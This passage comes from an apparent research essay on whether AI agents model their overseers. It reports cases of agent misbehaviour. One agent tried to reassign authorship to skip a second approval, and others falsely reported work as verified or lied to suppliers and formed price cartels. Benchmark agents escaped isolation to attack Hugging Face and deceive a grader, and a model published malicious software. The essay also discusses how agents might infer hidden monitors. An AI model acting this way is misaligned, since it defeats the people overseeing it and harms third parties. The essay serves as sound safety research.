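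In an outside test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The usual effect is probably smaller, because peralice chose the line that had seemed to have the strongest effect in earlier trials. The work also took only a couple of days. The test counted shortcuts rather than correct solutions, so it does not show whether Fable 5.2 solved the task honestly as often as it had appeared to solve it by cheating.

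## What do agents at work among people show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from training environments and staged tests, where a grader scores the agent. An agent doing a real job deals with customers, colleagues and approval rules, and usually nobody scores it. If the work itself leads agents to model their overseers, real use is the best place to see it. Open-ended tests, such as running a simulated business for a year, can demand more skill, but they also have a grader.

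### How often agents mention oversight in real use

OpenAI looked for metagaming in samples of its recent traffic and confirmed the flagged cases by hand. It found metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns in public use.

We can't compare these two figures, because they come from different models and one counts whole conversations while the other counts single turns. If each turn independently had a 0.03% chance of containing metagaming, a 20-turn conversation would have about a 0.6% chance of containing some, which is 60 times the Codex figure.

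These low rates also don't show that agents rarely model their overseers. The count leaves out anything the model didn't write down or the first check didn't flag. Claude Opus 5, for example, was much better at recognising tests than its unprompted remarks suggested. The count also leaves out predictions about people who are part of the task, such as the payment agent's guess that its reviewer will want a test. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the OpenAI figures about how well agents predict the people they work with.

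Agents seem to seldom reason openly about hidden graders in ordinary work, which fits the low grader awareness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5's activations during internal use. In the cases OpenAI confirmed, the model never showed awareness that it was in deployment. It showed general knowledge of oversight, and perhaps mistaken detection. The simplest explanation is that the model carried over a way of reasoning from training.

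### The second approval

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the clearest example of an agent acting on a prediction about oversight in real work. An employee asked the model to help merge a change into the company's code. The change needed two approvals because an agent had written it, while code written by a human needed only one. The model tried to record the employee as the author so that the employee's approval would be enough. A permission check blocked the attempt, and the model left that step to the employee.

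This is overseer-modelling at the levels of prediction and use, although the agent predicted an approval rule rather than a person's judgement. The rule could keep the agent from finishing the task, and its effect depended on something the agent could try to change. These are the conditions under which a task rewards predicting an overseer.

In part, the model may just have been following its own instruction, because it had saved a note in an earlier session telling itself always to name the human as author. But the note included the reason, and during the task the model worked out again that the employee could then approve the change alone. It evidently either didn't foresee the permission check or thought the attempt was worth making anyway.

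Anthropic found this case among 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. In nine of them, the model worked around a block instead of stopping, though some of those nine may not have involved a reviewer.

In the same sample, the model sometimes failed to predict an overseer. In 16 uses, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one of these, it told an employee that a reporting workflow was "verified end-to-end" without having run it. The employee ran it immediately, and it failed. The model could have predicted this if it had considered what the employee would do next. The false assurance looks more like a habit of reporting work as finished than an attempt to deceive someone who was about to check.

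In another case, the model noticed that an employee was in a video meeting and reasoned that it shouldn't take over the browser, but then used a tool that risked doing so. It had predicted what the employee would object to but didn't act on it. It later found a note in its memory saying that the employee preferred a different tool, which worked without trouble.

### Coding agents and their reviewers

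Coding agents now submit many pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A pull request is a proposed code change that somebody must accept, or merge, before it becomes part of a project, so researchers can study thousands of agents in the same position as our payment agent.

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents:

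| Agent | Share merged | Median time until merged or closed | Typical description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 hours | Many headings and lists |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 hours | Plain text, polite |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 hours | Long, with emojis |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 hours | Conventional title, little structure |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 hours | Long, with blocks of code |

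More structured descriptions went with faster responses from reviewers. Codex's changes were also smaller, and smaller changes are easier to review, so the faster responses don't show that Codex has learned what reviewers like. Watanabe and colleagues stress that they can't separate the effect of presentation from the difficulty of the task or the customs of each project. Presentation didn't determine the outcome. Cursor was polite and had the second-highest merge rate, even though it received the highest proportion of negative comments.

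Each agent had a recognisable average style, as we would expect if it wrote pull request descriptions out of habit. But an average could hide adjustments to particular reviewers, and the study didn't measure them. It provides no evidence that the agents modelled their overseers beyond knowing in general how pull requests should look.

Many of these agents had little human review to adapt to. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were accepted or rejected within about a minute, probably because the developer who had asked for the change accepted it straight away. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents and found review comments on only 1,501, or 22%. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing, while people often steered the coding agent instead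 of reviewing its code independently.

When people do review the code, agents don't seem unusually good at anticipating what they want. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. An agent that knew what its reviewer wanted should need fewer rounds. But reviewers may be more suspicious of AI-generated code, and agents may get different kinds of work.

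*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison that controls for some of these differences by looking at the same people in the same projects. Their pull requests were still less likely to be merged when they had used Claude Code. This could mean that developers predict their reviewers better than the agent does, or that they give the agent different tasks.

Rejection is also a poor sign that an agent misjudged its reviewer. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 cases by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% came from constraints in the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Among merged pull requests, only 15.4% needed a reviewer to give feedback or change the code.

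*Reviewing Beyond the Change* lists similar causes from other research, including duplicated work, failed tests and reviewers who never came back to a request. An agent that habitually submits small changes that pass the tests and don't repeat somebody else's work would avoid several of these problems, whoever the reviewer was.

None of these studies measured whether an agent changed its work for a particular reviewer, or whether doing so made acceptance more likely. Researchers could test this by giving one agent the same bugs in two projects whose reviewers have opposite preferences, letting it read their earlier comments, and checking whether its changes differed. Swapping some of the changes between the projects would show whether reviewers preferred the ones written for them. The agent would need to learn about each reviewer from past comments or from notes it keeps between sessions.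 The agent that tried to avoid a second approval had kept such a note, so this kind of learning is possible.

### Shops with real customers

Agents that run shops have to deal with many more kinds of people. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, installed an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Within a year it had moved on to stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

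According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had by then installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and customers sent them requests through Slack. An agent could stock a machine quite well by reading these requests, without predicting what anyone would want. It could also ask its human helpers. According to the instructions for the first shop, which Anthropic published, Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free, so the agent had less need to predict the answers.

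Mona, the agent that manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, shows that an agent can predict the people around it very badly while the business stays open. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week of inventory, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

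The staff count as overseers here because they correct the agent. Mona didn't foresee their objections, so these episodes don't reach the level of prediction. The café could keep running because the staff noticed the mistakes and made up for them. An agent can function with a poor model of its overseers if they correct it easily and often, at least until someone expects it to work alone.

The evidence from Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by an agent named Luna, is harder to interpret. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that Luna lied about what it had done in the store, watched its employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. Luna's false statements might have been attempts to influence what people believed, which would be overseer-modelling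 at the level of use. They might equally have been careless, like Mythos 5's claim about its untested workflow, and the summary doesn't give enough detail to decide.

Luna also oversees people itself. According to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, it fired an employee for repeated lateness and other problems, after humans had become involved. Luna needed information about the employee's behaviour, but it didn't need to predict how anyone who might review the decision would react.

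### A simulated year in business

Researchers can repeat the same year with different models in Andon Labs' simulations, which they can't do in real shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile, and handles problems such as delays. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

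Predicting what other parties will do matters for this score. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did poorly, mostly because of "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", according to an assessment quoted by Futurism. In one case, it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification. It could have avoided this by considering why a supplier might want early payment, but a fixed rule against paying in advance would also have worked.

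More recent models use other parties' expectations against them. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. To plan for the rival, the model had to predict how the rival would behave once it had no other supplier. Inventing the quote required much less prediction, since it is a stock bargaining trick that an agent could use on any supplier.

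However, suppliers and rivals don't grade, approve or correct the agent, so they aren't its overseers. The test is good evidence that success at long tasks can depend on predicting people, but much weaker evidence that it can depend on predicting overseers.

Customers who demand refunds are closer to overseers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a competitive version of the test. An agent that loses little by refusing a refund will keep the money whether or not it has predicted the customer's anger. Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but this general knowledge of the law didn't stop it from later moving towards similar arrangements. A simulation without a regulator gives an agent no financial reason to predict what one would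 do.

The agents may also have been thinking about their real overseer, whoever was running the test. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, and that it could rationalise bad conduct if it thought no real people would suffer. This is overseer-modelling at the level of detection, and it may affect the model's behaviour, so the simulations are a poor guide to how the same model would behave in a real shop.

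Opus 4.8 had largely given up the deceptive tactics of other Claude models, and it earned less. This suggests that exploiting suppliers and rivals pays in the simulation. But the models differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap in earnings came from honesty.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

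METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents it studied mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark would score them. METR used AI analysts to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the grader or access to it, and 89 showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

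This is the largest known case of agents acting on a model of their overseer, and the model was wrong. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks. They correctly detected that something would score them, but they also believed that an AI grader would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the answer illegitimately. They spent days trying to deceive this grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

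This could have happened even if the agents weren't unusually inclined to think about graders. They had been told in their instructions that other approaches would fail, and they had read the published paper about the benchmark, which gave them the idea of a grader that checks the record. They couldn't do their tasks at all, so they could pass only by getting round the scoring. The case therefore doesn't show that doing a task well requires attention to the grader. METR's sample also covers only agents that took part in the shared effort.

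The agents' pursuit of their own scores doesn't explain everything either, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the grader for the others.

METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but it found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. Its search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none of them did. The agents also seemed to assume that the grader wouldn't read their chains of thought. METR suggests that they may have learned this from training, because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought.

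This difference between graders and people fits the earlier analysis of incentives. The agents expected the automated grader to decide their result, so they tried to predict it. They had no comparable reason to predict the security staff until the staff interfered by cutting off the agents' access to Hugging Face. But METR warns that its AI analysts were often unreliable and might have missed subtler reasoning about humans.

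### A model that kept calling the internet a simulation

An agent can be very capable and still be wrong about where it is and who is affected. Anthropic analysed incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It kept asserting that everything it touched was part of a simulation.

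There were many signs that this was false. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action, one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When outside security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

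On its face, this is strong evidence against the idea that skill at long tasks gives an agent an accurate picture of its overseers. The model got through a long series of practical obstacles while apparently wrong about who it was dealing with. It knew about security scanners in general, but by its own account it hadn't detected that real ones were examining its work.

Anthropic doubts that Mythos 5's stated belief that the environment was simulated was entirely genuine, which weakens the evidence. When Anthropic paused the transcript early on and asked about possible effects on real systems, the model often said they were possible, but it did so less and less as it continued. Tools that read its activations found weak signs of unstated doubt, including in 19% of the actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated. Mythos 5 may have had better information about its situation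 than its reasoning suggested.

The model also seemed to take account of who would read its answers. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note the operators wouldn't see. If the model was telling its overseers what suited its purpose, this is overseer-modelling at the level of use. A simpler explanation is that the wording of the question changed the answer, as it did elsewhere in the investigation.

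The model's belief about whether the internet was real had surprisingly little influence on its actions. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of responses saying the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route.

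The model's tendency to continue what it has started may explain some of this. When Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since. An agent that returns to its plan so quickly may fail to act on information about its overseers even when it has plenty.

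A second model, which Anthropic used only for research, did try to find out where it was. It ran tests, misread many of the results and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. But when Anthropic replayed the episode from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When Anthropic replayed it from shortly after the original target had gone offline, with instructions that offered a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time. The drive to finish the task seems to have distorted its picture of its surroundings, which suggests that pressure to succeed can make an agent's understanding of its situation worse as well as better.

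The Mythos 5 incident also shows that an agent can mislead an overseer without predicting it. Anthropic later tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, on the transcript. The monitor would have missed the attack because the model's repeated claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed. The model had been arguing for its own interpretation, and Anthropic found no sign that it had tried to evade oversight.

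## Could an agent be kept ignorant of its overseers and still do the work?

Mythos 5 carried out a long attack while apparently wrong about whose systems it was touching. This ignorance was accidental and harmful. Some researchers have proposed using ignorance deliberately as a safety measure, by building an agent that is very good at its job but has little information about the people who judge it. The first proposals predate today's agents and would restrict what an AI knows about people in general. More recent work tries to remove a language model's knowledge of particular subjects, possibly including oversight.

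### AI that does not model minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a "behaviorist" version of the "genie", an AI that carries out limited orders from its users. The entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an AI that its designers have prevented from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The hope is that such an AI could master materials and machines but would be poor at manipulating its programmers.

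Approved models could still be useful. To plan a railway, an AI has to know roughly how many passengers arrive at a station at eight in the morning, but not what would persuade a council to accept the plan.

Arbital describes two ways to build such an AI. One is to make it notice when it is starting to model a mind and switch to an approved model. The other is to give it fixed, well-understood algorithms, shaped so that it is bad at modelling people. The first method requires reliably detecting whenever the AI is modelling a human, even indirectly through something humans have affected. This would be hard in an office, where people have affected nearly everything the payment agent handles, including the code, the bug reports and the deadlines.

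A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness. The commenter also argues that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something must already be badly wrong with it.

A related idea, *epistemic exclusion*, would keep an AI permanently uninformed about one subject. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the example of an AI that never knows or wants to know what is in your basement, whatever else it learns. Ordinary ignorance is weaker, because an agent that lacks some information may look for it once it becomes useful. If designers applied epistemic exclusion to the monitor, the payment agent wouldn't investigate it even when blocked commands were delaying its work.

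STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, restricts an AI's tasks as well as its knowledge. Developers would train the AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internals to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. But the AI might build other AIs that do model people. It also couldn't help with research on aligning AI with people, so the approach might make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

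### Why ignorance makes approval more informative

Kumar and Garrabrant gave the main argument for this kind of ignorance in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to the people who check it. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that their approval is better evidence of a good design if the AI doesn't know what looks good to people. Similarly, a high test score is better evidence that a student knows the material if the student studied the material rather than past tests.

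A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 30% of an AI's designs are good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about her, she mistakenly approves 10% of its bad designs. If it knows her tastes and designs for them, she approves 80% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | approved) = P(approved | good) × P(good) / P(approved).

For every 100 designs, this gives:

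| The AI | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the judge; 30% of designs are good | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Designs for her tastes; 30% are good | 27 | 56 | 33% |
| Designs for her tastes; 60% are good | 54 | 32 | 63% |

The last row covers the case where an AI with more information about people also designs better transit systems. Even if it produces twice as many good designs as the ignorant AI, a design the judge approves is less likely to be good. About 77% of its designs would have to be good for her approval to be as reliable as it was with the ignorant AI. But a city that could cheaply test each approved design might still prefer this AI, because it supplies more good ones.

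The argument depends on the AI using what it knows about the judge. If it knew her tastes but ignored them, her approval would be as informative as before, and the Kimi control model showed that an AI can have information about an overseer without using it. But the judge usually can't tell whether her AI is using what it knows.

An audit can still fail when the AI is ignorant of its overseers. If developers reject bad designs and adjust the AI until its designs pass, they are selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside an AI that models people while it works. They also expect ordinary programming mistakes to do less damage in an ignorant AI. For example, an error that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goal will probably do less harm if the goal concerns puzzles than if it concerns what people want.

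### What overseers could lose

In 2021, Garrabrant debated the idea with a DeepMind researcher who was more optimistic about overseeing AI. By then his main concern was that nobody inspecting an AI that models people could tell whether it was manipulating them. Earlier, he had worried more that such an AI might suddenly start doing so. If an AI may not think about people at all, an inspector only has to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. The task is much harder if the AI may model people for good purposes, because the inspector then has to distinguish honest uses of that information from manipulative ones.

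The DeepMind researcher replied that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task and much less on whether people supply its training feedback. A physics system could learn from human feedback and still know little about humans, while a sales system could not.

However, the two agreed that some kinds of feedback reveal more about the grader. Checking only whether a physics prediction came true reveals little about her, while also scoring the reasoning behind it reveals what she considers good reasoning. The DeepMind researcher guessed, with an admittedly invented number, that scoring the reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold. It might add 1% in a marketing system, which needs so much of that information anyway.

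Keeping an AI ignorant of its overseers can therefore make it harder to oversee. If people never grade its reasoning, it has to find its own ways of thinking, which may be too alien for anyone to follow. In the transit example, the judge's approvals would be more informative, but the judge would have less insight into how the AI reached its designs.

The researchers also disagreed about what happens as AI becomes more capable. The DeepMind researcher accepted that an AI somewhat smarter than people would have trouble turning on them without a model of them, but thought a vastly smarter AI with goals of its own might learn about people very quickly if it wanted more resources. Garrabrant didn't want anyone to rely on ignorant AI forever, but hoped it could produce technology that made a safer approach possible.

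Neither thought the plan was likely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted people to explore it because he was dissatisfied with the alternatives, while the DeepMind researcher thought the usual approach of using human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

### Which jobs would survive the restriction

An agent can do without information about people when something other than a person's judgement settles whether it has succeeded:

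| Task | What settles success | What the agent needs to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A proof checker | Almost nothing |
| Designing a protein that binds a target | A laboratory measurement | Almost nothing |
| Finding a stronger alloy | A strength test | Almost nothing |
| Planning a transit system | Cost, travel times and use | Where and when people travel |
| Repairing payment software | Tests and a reviewer | What the reviewer accepts |
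| Negotiating, managing staff or caring for a patient | What other people agree to, do or feel | A great deal |

The first three are valuable, but somebody who does understand people has to choose the theorem, the target or the alloy. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a system that doesn't model people needs others to turn useful work into exact, self-contained tasks. They add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

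An agent can also be ignorant of people without being ignorant of its overseers. A proof checker is an overseer, since it grades the agent's work, and the agent can't find proofs reliably unless it can predict which steps a correct checker would accept. If the checker has a bug, the agent might find and exploit it without knowing that people exist.

Jobs in the middle of the table can sometimes be divided. The payment company could give one agent a failing test and the relevant code, and have a person deal with the reviewer. That agent would need very little information about the reviewer. But for long-horizon tasks, somebody would have to make a great many decisions for the agent.

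In an exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano imagines an agent that consults a person at every important decision, and a copy that consults her only occasionally and otherwise predicts her answer. On a task with 500 such decisions, the first agent would interrupt her 500 times, while a copy that asked 2% of the time would interrupt her ten times. Christiano argues that constant consultation would quickly become impractical, and doubts that an agent could carry out instructions well without being able to make similar predictions about its user.

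Yudkowsky thinks some instructions require much less. An agent that avoids unnecessary side effects and reports any large ones could make a burrito without predicting what people think about AI making burritos. That is plausible when the agent can recognise a side effect without understanding why people mind it. It is less plausible for the payment agent, because deleting an old customer table might be routine maintenance or a disaster, depending on what the company wants to keep.

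### Filtering what a model reads

Language models learn about people and oversight from the human text they are trained on. The most direct way to prevent this is to remove the relevant text before training. The strongest studies so far have removed text on other subjects, mainly dangerous biology, but they show how well the method can work.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), each on 550 billion tokens. They used another model to compile a list of terms from papers on potentially dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them.

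The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When they couldn't see a list of possible answers, they performed at about the level of chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The ignorance was also hard to reverse. When the researchers finetuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps, the filtered models relearned it less readily than models with other safeguards.

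But the models could use the missing information when given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models performed well if they could read the abstract first. An agent with a web browser could likewise find and use a document about its monitor. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a paper the agents read during their work gave them the idea of a grader that checks the record.

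Results vary considerably between studies. In a 2025 filtering experiment, Anthropic scored documents for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. The model's accuracy on questions about harmful subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. It did not significantly reduce the model's general knowledge or performance on code and prose.

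*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is more encouraging. The study filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Its largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computation to learn the removed subject. So a larger model isn't automatically better at overcoming a filter, at least while it is learning only from text.

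Knowledge of oversight may be harder to remove from training data than knowledge of dangerous biology. A model can't easily guess the details of a laboratory procedure, but the idea that somebody may check a piece of work is simple and appears in stories about schools, restaurants and tax offices. A filter could remove every document about AI testing and still leave plenty of information about exams and auditors.

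### Removing text about AI and its overseers

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried removing text about AI itself. Their model was the same size as the one in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on a similar amount of text. Their filter looked for general discussion of AI and for negative portrayals of intelligent non-humans, such as evil computers in science fiction. It flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data in a later stage, which they replaced with other text.

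They then gave the models short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, for example, the model had to decide whether its successor would be loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

The filtered model lost little general ability. After further training in following instructions, it averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. The largest drop was from 0.33 to 0.28 on a test of spelling and other character-level skills. The researchers could train each model only once, so they couldn't tell how much of this was chance.

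These results suggest that a model can learn mathematics and general knowledge without much text about AI. They provide no evidence about long tasks, since the models weren't capable enough to work as agents. The scenarios measured which action a model chose, so they also don't show whether the filtered model was worse at predicting its overseers.

The same study gives a reason to prefer informed models. When Tice and colleagues kept the original text and added invented documents about AI behaving well, misaligned choices fell to 9%, far below the rate for the filtered model. Many of these documents described an AI that considered a misaligned action and rejected it. The researchers suggest that the filtered model did worse because it had seen almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. But they see a case for filtering some material, such as detailed discussion of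 how developers monitor chains of thought. That material could help a model infer when somebody is reading its reasoning.

In 2025, O'Brien was planning to filter out discussions of how people test and control AI. A later study by O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover tested more directly whether filtering can remove such information. They trained models from scratch with and without information relevant to subverting oversight, including strategies for doing so and defences against them. The filtered models had significantly less of this information but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. Because the two subjects are closely related, this is good evidence that a filter can be fairly precise.

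This result is still about what the model knows. To find out whether an agent needs the missing information for its work, researchers would have to give both models the same RL training on long tasks, compare their skill, and check whether the filtered model had become better at predicting its graders. It is not yet known whether the filtered model would stay ignorant through such training. Information about monitoring can affect behaviour. When Haskins, Chughtai and Engels added this information instead of removing it, their models behaved differently under monitoring.

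Filtering also makes a model less useful for some work. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* responds to the objection that a model trained this way would be a poor assistant for alignment researchers. It suggests training the model without this research, testing whether it is safe, and only then finetuning it on that research under close supervision. The tests would be more trustworthy, but the resulting assistant would no longer be ignorant of the filtered research.

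### Unlearning and removable parts

Developers can also try to remove information after training, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the model so that its activations on dangerous text become unrelated to the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay much the same.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking prevented models from using a dangerous passage included in the prompt. But finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, even though that finetuning wasn't meant to restore the information. Filtered models stayed ignorant after the same finetuning. Models with both safeguards generally resisted attacks best, but none withstood finetuning on biology papers combined with access to the relevant passage.

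An agent goes through a lot of RL after pretraining, so a safeguard that ordinary finetuning can undo might not last long. RL would also be less neutral than training on Wikipedia, because its scores depend on the graders the model is supposed to know nothing about.

*Gradient routing* takes a different approach, confining information to a part of the network that developers can later remove. In ordinary training, each example may adjust every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024) blocks some of these adjustments. In its simplest form, the update to parameter θ<sub>i</sub> after an example *x* is

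θ<sub>i</sub> ← θ<sub>i</sub> − η × *m*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) × ∂*L*(*x*)/∂θ<sub>i</sub>

Here *L* is the model's error on the example and η sets the size of the adjustment. The mask *m*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is 1 if the example may change that parameter and 0 if it may not. To confine information about monitoring to a reserved part of the network, developers would set the mask to 0 everywhere else for examples that discuss monitoring. They would delete the reserved part after training. Filtering is the extreme case in which the mask is 0 everywhere, so the model learns nothing from the example.

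With this method, a single training run could yield two models. A company could keep the complete one for trusted alignment researchers and use the reduced one as its payment agent. The method can also work when the labels for routing each example are simple or cover only some of the data. This matters because no list of keywords would catch everything a model learns about oversight. The o3 checkpoints, for instance, used "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or testing.

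Routing would work less well for information that the job requires. If the agent needs to predict its reviewer, it will learn about her from ordinary coding examples, and that information will end up in the parts of the network that developers keep. Deleting the reserved part would then remove little of it. If developers routed all of these examples to the reserved part, deleting it would remove coding skill too.

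### Could the agent work it out again?

Carlsmith's doubt about withholding information was that a sophisticated model could infer what was missing. A workplace offers plenty of clues. The payment agent might find a folder of monitoring logs, a permission that only the security team can grant, or comments from the reviewer. Whether these are enough depends on what the agent already believes and how strongly the clues point to an overseer. In terms of odds,

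odds of a monitor after a clue = odds before × *P*(clue | monitor) / *P*(clue | no monitor).

Suppose an ordinary model starts with odds of 4 to 1 that something is monitoring it, because it has read about monitoring, while a filtered model starts at 1 to 1,000. If the system is four times as likely to block a command without explanation when there is a monitor, five such blocks multiply the odds by 1,024. That brings the filtered model to slightly better than even, so filtering would have delayed the discovery by only a few blocks.

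The delay would be much longer if the blocks looked like ordinary technical faults. If each block were only 1.1 times as likely with a monitor as without one, the filtered model would need 73 of them to reach even odds that a monitor existed. If the monitor blocked 1% of the agent's commands, that would take about 7,300 commands. An agent that started each job without notes from the last one might never collect enough evidence, even if it reasoned perfectly.

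A monitor that only keeps a hidden log leaves no clues. Everything the agent sees is equally likely with or without the monitor, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds never change, however intelligent the agent is. The agent could still suspect a monitor because it has read that companies use them, and filtering could remove that suspicion. Filtering is therefore most promising for silent monitors, which an agent doesn't need to predict to do its job, and least promising for a reviewer whose comments the agent has to read.

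Training also gives the model clues about its overseers. When graders apply different standards and the prompts hint at which one is scoring, as with the strict and lenient reviewers, RL rewards the model for telling them apart, even if no document ever mentioned them. Filtering the text can't prevent this, because the information comes from the scores.

Some details of oversight can stay secret even from an agent that knows it has overseers. Tice has argued that laboratories should consider filtering out information about their specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms, partly because this could make metagaming less useful. Such details are harder to guess than the general fact that companies monitor their agents, and a company can change them if they leak. It can also randomize some of them. If the payment company reads a random tenth of its agent's logs, the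 agent may eventually work out the proportion, but it cannot infer whether anyone will read today's logs.

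## Could the training objective remove the reason to predict overseers?

An agent can know a great deal about its overseers and gain nothing by using that knowledge. Developers could therefore change what training rewards instead of trying to remove the knowledge. Most proposals of this kind weaken one form of overseer-modelling but leave another in place or even make it more useful.

### Scoring each step without its consequences

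Ordinary RL gives an action credit for whatever follows from it. If the payment agent disables the monitor at step 3, and this lets it copy the answers at step 40, a high final score strengthens both actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting this link. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a test.
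2. It receives any reward that the step earns immediately.
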